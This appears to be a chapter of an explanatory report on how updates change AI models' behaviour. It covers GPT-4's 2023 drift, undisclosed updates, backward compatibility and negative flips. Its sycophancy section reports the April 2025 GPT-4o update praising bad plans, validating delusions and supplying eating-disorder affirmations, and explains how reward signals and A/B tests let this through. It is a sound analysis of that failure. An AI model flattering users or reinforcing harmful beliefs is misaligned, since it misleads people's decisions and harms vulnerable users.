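Narayanan and Kapoor's wider objection was to the word "worse". They distinguished a model's capabilities, meaning what it can do given the right prompt, from its behaviour, meaning what it does in response to a particular prompt. Most capabilities, they explained, come from pre-training, which takes months for the largest models and isn't repeated by vendors. Behaviour depends heavily on fine-tuning, which is much cheaper and which vendors do regularly. They therefore expected behaviour to vary a good deal while capabilities stayed roughly the same, and they found nothing in the preprint that contradicted this.

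The programming test supports them most clearly. Chen and colleagues took 50 recent "easy" problems from LeetCode, a site that runs submitted programs against its own tests, and submitted the model's output unedited. The prompt asked for only the code. In June, GPT-4 put three backticks (```) before and after the code, probably so that a chat window would display it neatly, but LeetCode cannot run a program that contains them.

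*GPT-4 has been severely downgraded (topic curation)*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reproduces an outsider's recount of the same 50 problems. LeetCode accepted 26 of the March answers and 5 of the June answers as sent. With the extra marks removed, it accepted 35 of the June answers. The revised paper reports the same results as 52%, 10% and 70%. GPT-4 had become better at writing these programs but worse at returning them in the requested format. For GPT-3.5, formatting explains nearly all of the change. Its score fell from 22% to 2% as sent, but rose from 46% to 48% with the extra text removed.

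The happy numbers result is less settled. The June version may still have been able to work through the steps if given a different instruction, but Chen and colleagues report only the two prompts. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that fine-tuning can suppress a capability, and a capability that no ordinary prompt brings out is of little use. In slides from that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) summarised their finding as "No evidence of capability degradation", which is a more careful claim than saying that GPT-4 had lost nothing.

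Many regular users believed that OpenAI had deliberately weakened GPT-4 to save on computing, and they took the preprint as confirmation. OpenAI denied it. Narayanan and Kapoor, who were also responding to this rumour, found no support for it in the data, and Zaharia confirmed that he and his co-authors were not suggesting it.

### Why the distinction does not help the operator

Suppose an operator's software ran GPT-4's answers directly as programs. After the switch to the June version, its success rate on these problems would fall from 52% to 10%, and knowing that the new version was better at programming would not fix the software. A competitor whose software already removed stray text would see its success rate rise from 52% to 70% after the same update. Both results depend on the model and on what the operator had assumed about the form of its answers, just as the contract firm's script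 for reversing dates depended on the old date format.

A shift in formatting is easy to fix once someone notices it, but Chen and colleagues warn that it can be hard to spot when the code is one part of a longer process. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that changes in behaviour can do harm, because people put a lot of work into finding prompts that suit their purposes and those prompts may stop working.

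Better formatting may also explain much of GPT-4's rise from 1.2% to 37.8% on the look-up questions. GPT-4 answered these through LangChain, a popular toolkit for building applications on language models, and LangChain required each reply to be in a fixed format. In March, GPT-4 sometimes found the right answer but put it in the wrong format, and LangChain returned an error message. Chen and colleagues give an example of this but don't report how much of the rise it explains.

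### Following instructions

In the revision, Chen and colleagues proposed that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions and that this caused most of the declines. To test this, they wrote simple instructions that required no subject knowledge.

One instruction asked for "yes" or "no" in square brackets. The March version complied 99.5% of the time and the June version 0.5%. The June version supplied the brackets but capitalised the word inside them, which a human reader would hardly notice but which would cause a program looking for the lower-case word to miss the answer. Another instruction was not to apologise or mention being an AI when responding to a sensitive question. Compliance fell from 74% to 19%, a more substantive change than the capitalisation.

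The March and June versions of GPT-4 followed the instructions "remove quotations" and "add a comma to each word" about equally well when given them separately. When the two instructions were combined, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 24 points between March and June, and it tended to put a comma after every letter.

The explanation accounts for the missing steps, the marks around the code and some of the refusals, but not for the LangChain result, where the June version kept to the required format better than the March version. GPT-3.5 also showed no consistent change. It is safer to conclude only that the update changed which instructions GPT-4 followed reliably, and that operators had no list of those instructions.

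### Were these versions silent updates?

Later papers often cite this study as proof that models change while their version stays the same. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, describes the changes as "not accompanied by version-string changes". *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the claim that many updates happen silently.

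Both descriptions are misleading. Chen and colleagues compared snapshots that OpenAI had named separately. OpenAI announced the newer one, gpt-4-0613, on 13 June in *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), and said that the alias gpt-4 would switch to it on 27 June. Anyone who wanted the March version could request gpt-4-0314. OpenAI had planned to withdraw that snapshot in September, but on 20 July, two days after the preprint appeared, it extended support to at least June 2024. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) correctly describes the study as a comparison of versions.

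So the move was not silent by Abraham and Bucknall's definition. Operators who used the alias got a different model under the same name, but OpenAI had given two weeks' public notice, a version number and a date. In the notice, OpenAI promoted a new ability to call other software and better control through the system prompt, but did not warn that code would come with extra marks around it or that requests for step-by-step reasoning might stop working. In the July addition, OpenAI acknowledged that performance on some tasks might get worse, and gave this as its reason for letting API customers pin a version.

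The study also has little to say about the ChatGPT chatbot itself, despite its title, because the researchers used the API.

### Measurements on newer models

The closest recent study in breadth is *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026), which ran about a hundred everyday tasks daily on 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, from 17 to 31 August 2026. The tasks ranged from naming birds in photographs to decoding ciphers. Scores varied enough from day to day for some models to swap places in the ranking, but no model consistently improved or declined.

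The team did not test some of the more expensive models every day and normally asked each question once per run, so the daily changes in scores may be little more than chance. In a trial the month before, GPT-5.6 Sol's score dipped slightly between 26 and 27 July, and on 29 July OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after release. The timing suggests a link, but one small dip in a nine-day trial is weak evidence. GardenBench also marks a correct answer wrong if the model adds any text to it, as Anthropic's models often did. The same scoring choice made the 2023 results hard to interpret.

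In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) ran a longer series of tests on an older model. They gave a pinned snapshot of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. They found no systematic drift in 6,930 answers, but they did find daily and weekly rhythms that accounted for about 20% of the variation in the ten-answer averages. Each rhythm moved the average by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas chance would typically move it by about 0.08. They suggest that busy servers may cause the rhythms, but they had no data on server load.

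*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) found almost no such pattern. The hour of the day explained under 0.11% of the variation in whether a model answered a given question correctly, and the day of the week under 0.04%. These figures are not directly comparable with Tschisgale and Wulff's 20%, which is based on averages of ten answers. Averaging removes much of the chance variation and makes any rhythm look larger. Even so, their 20% would correspond to roughly 2% for single answers, still far more than 0.11%. Users therefore have little evidence for choosing one hour over another.

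Test results differ much more from version to version than from day to day. *The Moving Target* (2026) tested successive generations of several lines of open models for truthfulness and similar qualities. The average score moved up or down by 8 points per generation, compared with the 2 or so expected from sampling error alone. In *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026), researchers asked Google's Gemini to classify 12 mathematics tasks for teachers, then asked again seven weeks later, after Google had moved from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3 Flash. Gemini got 7 right each time, but not the same 7. Twelve tasks are too few to estimate how common this is, but a teacher who had noted which kinds of task Gemini got wrong would have had to redo those notes.

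Formatting still changes too. Figures in *Feedback Forensics* (2025) show that GPT-5-Chat used much more bold and italic text than GPT-4o, and that GPT-5.1-Chat and GPT-5.3-Chat used much less. These were openly named releases, but software tuned to the layout of one could easily mishandle the output of the next.

The clearest candidate for a large change under an unchanged name is in how a model behaves in long conversations. In October 2025, Kirgis and colleagues tested gpt-5-chat-latest, an alias for the model then used in ChatGPT. They used the same 14 opening prompts, about conspiracies, delusions and similar subjects, that another project had used to test the alias in August. In August, harmful behaviour such as reinforcing a delusion was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour such as urging the user to seek help. By October, the ratio had roughly reversed. GPT-4o barely changed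 between the same two months, so a difference in method is a less likely explanation. But 14 conversations are a small sample, and a language model graded them.

A more dramatic case is less convincing. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports opposite results from eight runs in May 2026 and eight in June on the same named GPT-4o snapshot, and calls a silent update the only plausible explanation. But all eight June runs gave exactly zero, which could result from either a change in the model or a fault in the measurement software.

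Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction remains useful for today's models, which adjust how long they reason. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a pinned model whose answers to moral questions shifted between June and August 2026. In June, the model reasoned before answering in 59% of runs. In August, the researchers could get it to reason again by requesting maximum effort, but then it did so in every run. They suggest that "a policy, not a capability" may have changed, and they treat the maximum-effort setting as a new configuration because it did not reproduce the June behaviour.

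None of these studies compares two dated versions of a current model on as wide a range of tasks as Chen and colleagues used in 2023. The 2023 percentages describe two models that are now long out of date, and they cannot be used to estimate how much a 2026 update is likely to change a score.

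## How did an unannounced update make ChatGPT sycophantic in April 2025?

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users and agree with them when it should have objected. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. This behavior was harder to score than most of the changes Chen and colleagues measured in GPT-4, which showed up in answers that a person or a program could mark right or wrong.

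Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. A sycophantic model praises an idea because praise pleases the person who had it, whether or not the idea is good. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

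In the best-known example, a Reddit user described to ChatGPT a joke plan to sell "shit on a stick". ChatGPT called the plan genius and, by the user's account, recommended investing $30,000. Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes part of the reply, which praised the user for having thought through production, safety and marketing. Other replies were more worrying. When a user wrote that they felt they were both "god" and a "prophet", ChatGPT answered that this was "incredibly powerful", according to Fortune. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that another user feigned an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT supplied.

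People chose these screenshots because they were shocking, and some of the users were testing the model with invented problems. The screenshots don't show how often ChatGPT replied like this. OpenAI's confirmation is better evidence that the model had changed.

### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. That day its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". Neowin (2025) reported that the new version was available only in ChatGPT at that point, so operators using the API did not yet have it.

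Over the weekend, users posted screenshots while OpenAI watched early usage and feedback. By Sunday, the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it edited the system prompt as a quick remedy. Willison believes that OpenAI removed an instruction to match the user's "vibe", though the company had not confirmed this. VentureBeat (2025) reported that Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, later told Reddit users that system prompts are too blunt a tool for teaching a model to disagree gracefully.

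On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. It published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a much fuller one on 2 May.

In less than a week, the name GPT-4o referred to the old version, the new version, the new version with a different system prompt, and the old version again. Both the release and the rollback were gradual, so two people using ChatGPT on the same afternoon could have had different versions.

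### How the rewards may have combined

OpenAI builds a ChatGPT model by taking a model already trained on a large body of text and training it further to act as an assistant, a stage called post-training. The model first learns from examples of ideal answers. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes answers to prompts, several reward signals score each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Separate signals might measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal determines what the model learns to do when the signals conflict.

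The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

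An invented example shows how two changes can each pass a test but fail together. A user proposes a bad business plan, and the model can give a candid or a flattering answer. The original signal scores the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. Two new signals, A and B, each score the candid answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9.

| Signals used in training | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
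|---|---|---|
| Original only | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 70% original, 30% A | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 70% original, 30% B | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 40% original, 30% A, 30% B | 0.56 | 0.74 |

A team that tested signals A and B separately would find that candid answers still scored higher than flattering ones each time. When both signals are used together, flattering answers score higher, and training then makes them more common. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them, but it also evaluates the combined model before release.

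The actual causes may have been more complicated. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". It did not publish the model's weights or any results from retraining the model with one change left out, which would be the obvious way to find which change was responsible. OpenAI had seen some cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

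The two explanations also differ in emphasis. On 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it routinely used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to shape its models. Three days later, it said the update had added a reward signal based on that data. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that OpenAI seemed not to have used the data this way before, since the company had collected it for years. OpenAI may have used the data differently in earlier versions, but it does not explain how.

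### Why the update passed review

OpenAI put the new model through four kinds of check before releasing it.

| Check | What it covers | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks | Experienced staff talk with the model | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly misuse by malicious users, plus high-stakes questions such as those about suicide | No result published; no release test for sycophancy |
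| A/B test | A small number of users try the new model | They seemed to like it |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but none of that work was yet part of the release process. OpenAI did have tests for hallucination (stating invented facts) and deception, but used them mostly to track general progress, not to block a release.

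The A/B test was a poor safeguard against sycophancy because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If training had taught the model to win approval by flattering people, flattery would also have raised its ratings in the test. The good result was therefore weak evidence that the model was more helpful. Asking users a month later whether the advice had worked might have given a different result, but it would have delayed the release by that long.

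None of the expert testers had explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of those impressions when its measurements looked good. It released the model and later called this "the wrong call". Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting the measurements over the testers' impressions.

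The mistake is easier to see in hindsight, because experienced testers probably find something slightly odd about most new models. OpenAI hasn't published how often such doubts turn out to matter, so it is hard to tell how many good updates a stricter rule would delay. OpenAI nevertheless committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let volunteers try some updates before release.

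### What OpenAI told users

OpenAI did give some public notice of the update. Besides Altman's post, its *Model Release Notes* contain an entry dated 25 April that mentions better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations "toward productive outcomes". On 2 May, OpenAI acknowledged that it had expected the effect to be fairly subtle and so had not announced the update proactively, and that its release notes had said too little.

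The entry gave vague notice, because a user who read it would have learned that ChatGPT's manner had changed but not that its praise had become less reliable. It also fails Abraham and Bucknall's stricter test, which requires a specific named version, because OpenAI gave a date but kept the name GPT-4o. The company had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT in under a year, all under that name.

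OpenAI could have told people that it had added a reward for answers users liked and that some testers had doubts, even though it could not have warned them about sycophancy it had not recognised. Most people would have skipped such a note, but journalists and researchers might have known where to look for problems.

OpenAI had already written in its August 2024 release notes that it would like to explain exactly how a new version's responses differed, but that measuring and communicating such differences was still a research problem. That November, its entry for an update to GPT-4o mini consisted of one sentence about which users had received it. After the sycophancy episode, a user complained on OpenAI's developer forum, in a thread titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, that a Twitter post was not enough.

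### What the rollback could not undo

Someone who had tested business ideas on ChatGPT for a year might have learned that it usually objected to bad ones, and so treated its approval as modest evidence that an idea was good. Suppose that of 100 ideas, 50 are good and 50 are bad, and that the old model praises 40 of the good ones and 10 of the bad. An idea it praises then has an 80% chance of being good. If the updated model praises 49 of the good ideas and 45 of the bad, that chance falls to 52%, barely above the 50% chance for an idea picked at random. These numbers are invented, but praise from any model that praises nearly everything is weak evidence.

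She would see only the praise for her own idea, which would look much like earlier praise that had been justified. She would have little sign that everyone else was getting enthusiastic replies too. People who submitted absurd ideas caught the problem quickest because they already knew the right answer.

After OpenAI restored the old model, its praise was as informative as before. But she could not learn from the rollback that the reply she received on Saturday was less informative than the one from the week before. If she had already resigned from her job or signed a lease, the rollback came too late. OpenAI explained the update in two public posts, neither of which describes any attempt to contact people who had asked for advice during those days or to mark the affected conversations. The company had about 500 million weekly users but did not estimate how many had received sycophantic answers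 or acted on them, so the size of the harm is unknown.

Old conversations could also carry some of the effect forward. If a user returned to Saturday's conversation, the restored model would receive the earlier replies that called her plan brilliant. It is uncertain how much this influenced its new replies.

The rollback could also lead to the opposite mistake, since someone who had read about the episode but not the repair might keep dismissing every compliment from ChatGPT, including deserved ones. The restored version may still have been somewhat sycophantic, as OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o before the update. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, argued that people had noticed the sycophancy only because GPT-4o was so bad at flattery. He expects future models to flatter more skilfully.

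### How well OpenAI has kept its promise

On 2 May 2025, OpenAI promised to communicate proactively about updates to the models in ChatGPT, "whether 'subtle' or not", and to explain the known limitations of each update. Its later release notes are mostly better than the earlier ones. On 12 May, it reported an edit to GPT-4o's instructions that only helped the model call the image generator when a user wanted a picture. In June, it warned that an update to ChatGPT's voice mode might reduce audio quality and that the voice still occasionally produced gibberish or sounds resembling advertisements.

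But OpenAI did not list every update in its release notes. On 6 June 2025, it disclosed that it was withdrawing a snapshot of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, because its monitoring had detected more content flags. It had deployed the snapshot less than a week earlier, and the release notes have no entry for that deployment.

A longer delay in disclosure followed in 2026. On 10 January, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasoned at its Standard and Light settings, after finding that users preferred faster answers. It also reduced the Extended setting by accident. It disclosed both changes on 4 February, when it restored Extended. For 25 days, people who had chosen Extended got less reasoning than before.

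OpenAI mentioned both changes while reversing at least part of them. A change it never had reason to reverse might not appear in the notes, so outsiders cannot use the notes to calculate what share of changes OpenAI discloses.

OpenAI has kept the promise about limitations less well. Between January and May 2026, it published five entries about changes to the tone or style of its Instant models, which answer without long reasoning. It promised responses that were more conversational, more measured or easier to read, but mentioned no known weakness in the new behaviour. When it made the larger change of switching the default to GPT-5.5 Instant that May, however, it let paying users keep GPT-5.3 Instant for three months, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). Those who noticed a difference could therefore go back and compare the two.

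### Unexplained swearing in August 2026

In August 2026, ChatGPT users began reporting that it swore more. Jordan News' *ChatGPT uses profanity more frequently as users notice sudden shift* relays examples collected by Business Insider, including a recipe with an expletive in its line about sliced green onions. Some users had assumed ChatGPT was copying how they spoke. One Australian thought the change made conversations more natural.

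The reports roughly coincided with a change of default model. On 6 August 2026, in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, OpenAI announced an updated GPT-5.6 Sol for Plus and Pro subscribers and a move to GPT-5.6 Luna for users of the free version and the cheaper Go plan. The company promised more focused answers, less unnecessary formatting and a correction "when simply agreeing wouldn't be useful", but did not mention profanity.

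TechRadar's AI editor proposed another cause in *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs*. OpenAI had just revised its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The Spec discourages swearing by default but lets the context of a conversation override this. The dates suggest that the revision was not the original cause. OpenAI published it on 18 August, and an Arabic report from the same day, Khaberni's *ChatGPT بات أكثر استخدامًا للألفاظ النابية.. مستخدمون يلاحظون تغيرًا مفاجئًا* (2026), described two weeks of complaints. OpenAI's summary of the revision also does not mention swearing.

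The new default models fit the dates better, but nobody has confirmed that they were responsible. The reports also don't include a count of how often ChatGPT swore before and after the change. Once a few screenshots spread, people may have started noticing and posting words they would previously have ignored.

OpenAI eventually provided such a count for an earlier oddity. It found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose 175% after GPT-5.1 launched, as Gizmodo reported, but apparently was not very concerned at the time. The company investigated months later, after GPT-5.4 had made the habit worse and users had complained. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit to rewards used in training an optional "Nerdy" personality. The increase in swearing could have a similar origin, but that is a guess.

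TechRadar's editor preferred the new manner but wrote that it "broke my mental model" of how ChatGPT talks. Unlike unearned praise, an unexpected swear word alerts the user that something may have changed. OpenAI's promise required it to tell users if it knew that its new models swore more, and if it didn't know, it could still have investigated and published its findings. It declined to comment on the reports, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* from 14 August to 30 October 2026 contain no entry about swearing.

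## Can a more accurate model make its users' decisions worse?

OpenAI soon admitted that the update that made ChatGPT sycophantic had made it worse. An update that makes a model more accurate can also do harm, as it did in the imaginary contract firm. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues proposed a way to measure this risk and to train models that reduce it. They studied a simple arrangement in which an AI system recommends an action and a person decides whether to take it.

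### The doctor and her elderly patients

The team's shorter paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), uses a hospital as its example. A doctor relies on an AI system to predict which patients will be readmitted after discharge, so she can enrol them in a costly support programme. The system is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. Its developer then replaces it with a system that is right 98% of the time but makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about the new errors, so she may make the wrong decision for some of those patients.

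For example, suppose the old model is wrong about 50 patients in 1,000, none of them elderly. The doctor checks every prediction about younger patients but none about elderly ones. If we assume for simplicity that her checks always catch errors, she misses none of the 50. The new model is wrong about only 20 patients, but all 20 are elderly, and the old model would have been right about all of them. She still doesn't check predictions about elderly patients, so she misses all 20 errors.

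A colleague who never checked anything would do better after the update, with 20 uncaught errors instead of 50.

### The compatibility score

In software engineering, an update is backward compatible if older programs that depend on the software still work. Bansal and colleagues apply the idea to a user's beliefs about an AI. An update is locally compatible with her mental model if the new model is right in every case where the old one was right and she trusts the AI.

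A vendor with thousands of users can't track when each of them trusts the model. Bansal and colleagues therefore also define a globally compatible update, in which the new model is right in every case the old model got right. Such an update is safe for every user, whatever their existing beliefs about the model. If the new hospital model made its 20 new errors on younger patients, the update would not be globally compatible, but it would still be locally compatible for this doctor because she checks those patients anyway.

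Few real updates avoid new errors altogether, so the team uses a score:

compatibility score = cases both models get right ÷ cases the old model gets right

In the hospital, the old model was right about 950 patients and the new one is right about 930 of those, so the score is 930/950, or about 0.98.

Although that score is high, it is the lowest these two accuracies allow, because a model that makes only 20 errors can make at most 20 on cases the old model got right. The score also counts every patient equally, whether or not the doctor would have checked the prediction. An operator that knows which predictions its staff don't check would learn more by calculating the score for those cases alone. If 200 of the 1,000 patients were elderly, the score for them would be 180/200, or 0.90.

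The formula from Bansal and colleagues gives a score of 0 only if the new model gets wrong everything that the old one got right. They write that the score would be 0 if all the new model's errors were new, but in the hospital example all 20 errors are new and the score is above 0.

### A game with an unreliable assistant

Bansal and colleagues built a web game called CAJA to test whether incompatible updates make users' decisions worse. They hired players on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Players sorted box-like objects into defective and not defective with the help of an AI called Marvin. They could see an object's shape, colour and size but not its contents. The game assigned the correct labels at random, so players could get better at judging Marvin but not the objects.

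In each round, Marvin recommended a label and the player either accepted it or pressed "compute", which always gave the correct answer but earned nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. Marvin started out 80% accurate, so a player who always accepted would break even, gaining 4 cents 80 times and losing 16 cents 20 times in every 100 rounds. To make money, players had to work out when Marvin was wrong. In one version, for example, it was wrong about every blue square.

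The game lasted 150 rounds. At round 75, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%, in one of three ways:

| Group | Where Marvin went wrong after the update |
|---|---|
| Same error boundary | Within the same visible pattern as before |
| Compatible | In a narrower part of the old pattern, such as small blue squares |
| Incompatible | In a pattern that included objects he used to get right |

The researchers compared these groups with players who had the 80% version throughout. Players with a compatible update scored higher than this group, but those with an incompatible update scored lower, even though their version of Marvin was more accurate. Their scores dropped after round 75 and then levelled off as they learned the new pattern.

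The payoffs help explain the drop. Suppose 20 of every 100 objects are blue squares. A player who checks those and accepts Marvin's recommendations on the rest earns $3.20 per 100 rounds. If an update moves his errors to 15 objects that are not blue squares, a player who carries on as before accepts 65 correct recommendations and 15 wrong ones, and earns only 20 cents. If his errors instead shrink to 15 of the 20 blue squares, she still earns $3.20 even if she doesn't notice the change, and could earn $3.40 by learning the new pattern. A lighter penalty would make the drop smaller but would not remove it. With a penalty of 4 cents, the player facing the moved errors would earn $2.00, still less than the $3.20 she earned before the update.

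The result shows that a more accurate assistant can make people's decisions worse. It can't show how often this happens with real products, because the researchers chose where Marvin would make mistakes.

### How compatible are ordinary updates?

Bansal and colleagues next examined whether normal retraining produces compatible updates. They trained an old model on 200 examples and its replacement on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 runs. The models predicted whether a convicted person would commit another crime, whether a borrower would fail to repay, or whether a patient would die in hospital. They used both logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a case, and a small neural network.

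The table gives each model's AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a person who had the predicted outcome, such as a default, than to one who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

| Prediction | Method | AUC, old to new | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 to 0.72 | 0.72 |
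| Credit risk | Logistic regression | 0.72 to 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Death in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.68 to 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 to 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Credit risk | Neural network | 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Death in hospital | Neural network | 0.71 to 0.84 | 0.76 |

Every replacement had a better AUC than the model it replaced, but each failed on at least 24% of the cases the old model had gotten right. The highest failure rate on those cases was 60%.

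That figure is surprisingly low, since tossing a coin would score about 0.5. This may be partly because AUC depends only on how well a model ranks people by risk, whereas the compatibility score depends on its yes-or-no predictions. A replacement could rank patients better but use a different cutoff, and so disagree with the old model about many of them. The old model was also trained on just 200 examples, and a commercial vendor would seldom be replacing anything so crude. The scores show that better accuracy does not guarantee compatibility, but they are a poor guide to how compatible a commercial update would be.

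### Training a model to avoid new errors

Training normally adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that grows when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. The usual loss ignores what the previous model got right, so training has no reason to preserve it. Bansal and colleagues add a term that they call dissonance:

total loss = L + λ × D

L is the usual loss. D, the dissonance, equals L for a case the old model got right and 0 for a case it got wrong. The developer chooses λ (lambda) to set how much compatibility matters. If λ is 1, an error on a case the old model got right counts twice as much as the same error elsewhere. If λ is 3, it counts four times as much.

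The team also tried training the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities, either on every case or only on those the old model got right. Both versions did worse on all three kinds of prediction. The old model was less accurate and its probabilities were less reliable, so copying them passed on some of its faults.

Raising λ at first improved compatibility with little loss in predictive performance, as measured by AUC. Beyond roughly the middle of the range, each further gain in compatibility reduced AUC by more. A developer could therefore release a somewhat more compatible model with almost no loss in performance, but a fully compatible one would require a larger loss.

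Whether a larger sacrifice is worthwhile depends on what users do. Suppose the hospital's developer could release a third model that is wrong about 30 patients, all of them among the 50 that the old model got wrong. The uncaught errors per 1,000 patients would be:

| | Old model | More accurate model | Compatible model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total errors | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Uncaught by the doctor, who checks younger patients | 0 | 20 | 0 |
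| Uncaught by her colleague, who checks nobody | 50 | 20 | 30 |

The compatible model is better for the doctor, but her colleague would do better with the more accurate one. If the developer gives everyone the compatible model, it protects the doctor's patients but leaves her colleague's patients worse off than the more accurate model would.

Another option is to teach users where the new model goes wrong. Bansal and colleagues doubt that this will always be practical. Vendors may update often, and experts don't have time to be retrained repeatedly. One update can also change the pattern of errors in many places, and it is often impossible to compute a summary of the changes that a person could understand. Confidence scores might help users decide when to check, but they are often a poor guide to whether the model is right. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* still recommends better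 ways of explaining to users how the model has changed when compatibility would reduce accuracy too much.

### Negative flips in language models

The models in these experiments gave yes-or-no predictions. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, looked for the same problem in language models. They counted negative flips, cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of all test cases that flip this way, whereas the compatibility score considers only the cases that the old model got right. The two are related by a simple formula:

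compatibility score = 1 − (negative flip rate ÷ old model's accuracy)

The researchers trained a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to adapt openly available base models to particular tasks. They then replaced each base model with its successor and trained a new adapter in the same way. The table shows some of their results on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The last column applies the formula above to their figures.

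| Update | Test | Accuracy, old to new | Negative flips | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | HellaSwag | 72.7% to 72.9% | 10.3% | 0.86 |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | HellaSwag | 69.8% to 78.0% | 3.1% | 0.96 |
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | GSM8K | 24.5% to 33.1% | 8.5% | 0.65 |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | GSM8K | 30.0% to 48.2% | 5.9% | 0.80 |
| Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 | GSM8K | 3.4% to 30.0% | 2.0% | 0.41 |

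Llama's accuracy on HellaSwag hardly changed, but one answer in ten went from right to wrong and about as many went from wrong to right.

Echterhoff and colleagues found more negative flips when the two models were closer in accuracy. This is partly because a very weak old model has few correct answers to lose. Phi 1 had solved only 3% of the mathematics problems, so its negative flip rate was just 2%, even though the new model failed more than half of the problems Phi 1 had solved. Few people would have relied on such a weak model, so these losses probably matter little. The Llama result in mathematics is more troubling, because the new model solved more problems overall but failed about a third of those the old one had solved.

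A change from one wrong answer to another can matter too. If a translator knows that a model always translates a legal term with the same wrong word, she can search for that word and correct it. If an update makes the model use a different wrong word, her search finds nothing. Neither the compatibility score nor the negative flip rate counts this change, because both answers are wrong. Echterhoff and colleagues therefore propose a second rate that counts every case where the new answer is wrong and differs from the old one.

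Summaries have no single right answer, so each one was scored by how many words it shared with a summary written by a person. The average score barely changed between Llama 1 and Llama 2, but 49% of summaries scored lower with Llama 2. This figure includes even tiny drops, so it doesn't mean that half of the summaries became noticeably worse.

To reduce negative flips, the researchers train a "compatibility adapter". It begins as a copy of the new model's adapter and goes through the training examples again, predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training moves its probabilities towards those of the new model when its prediction is correct, and otherwise towards those of the old model, which may have predicted the token correctly.

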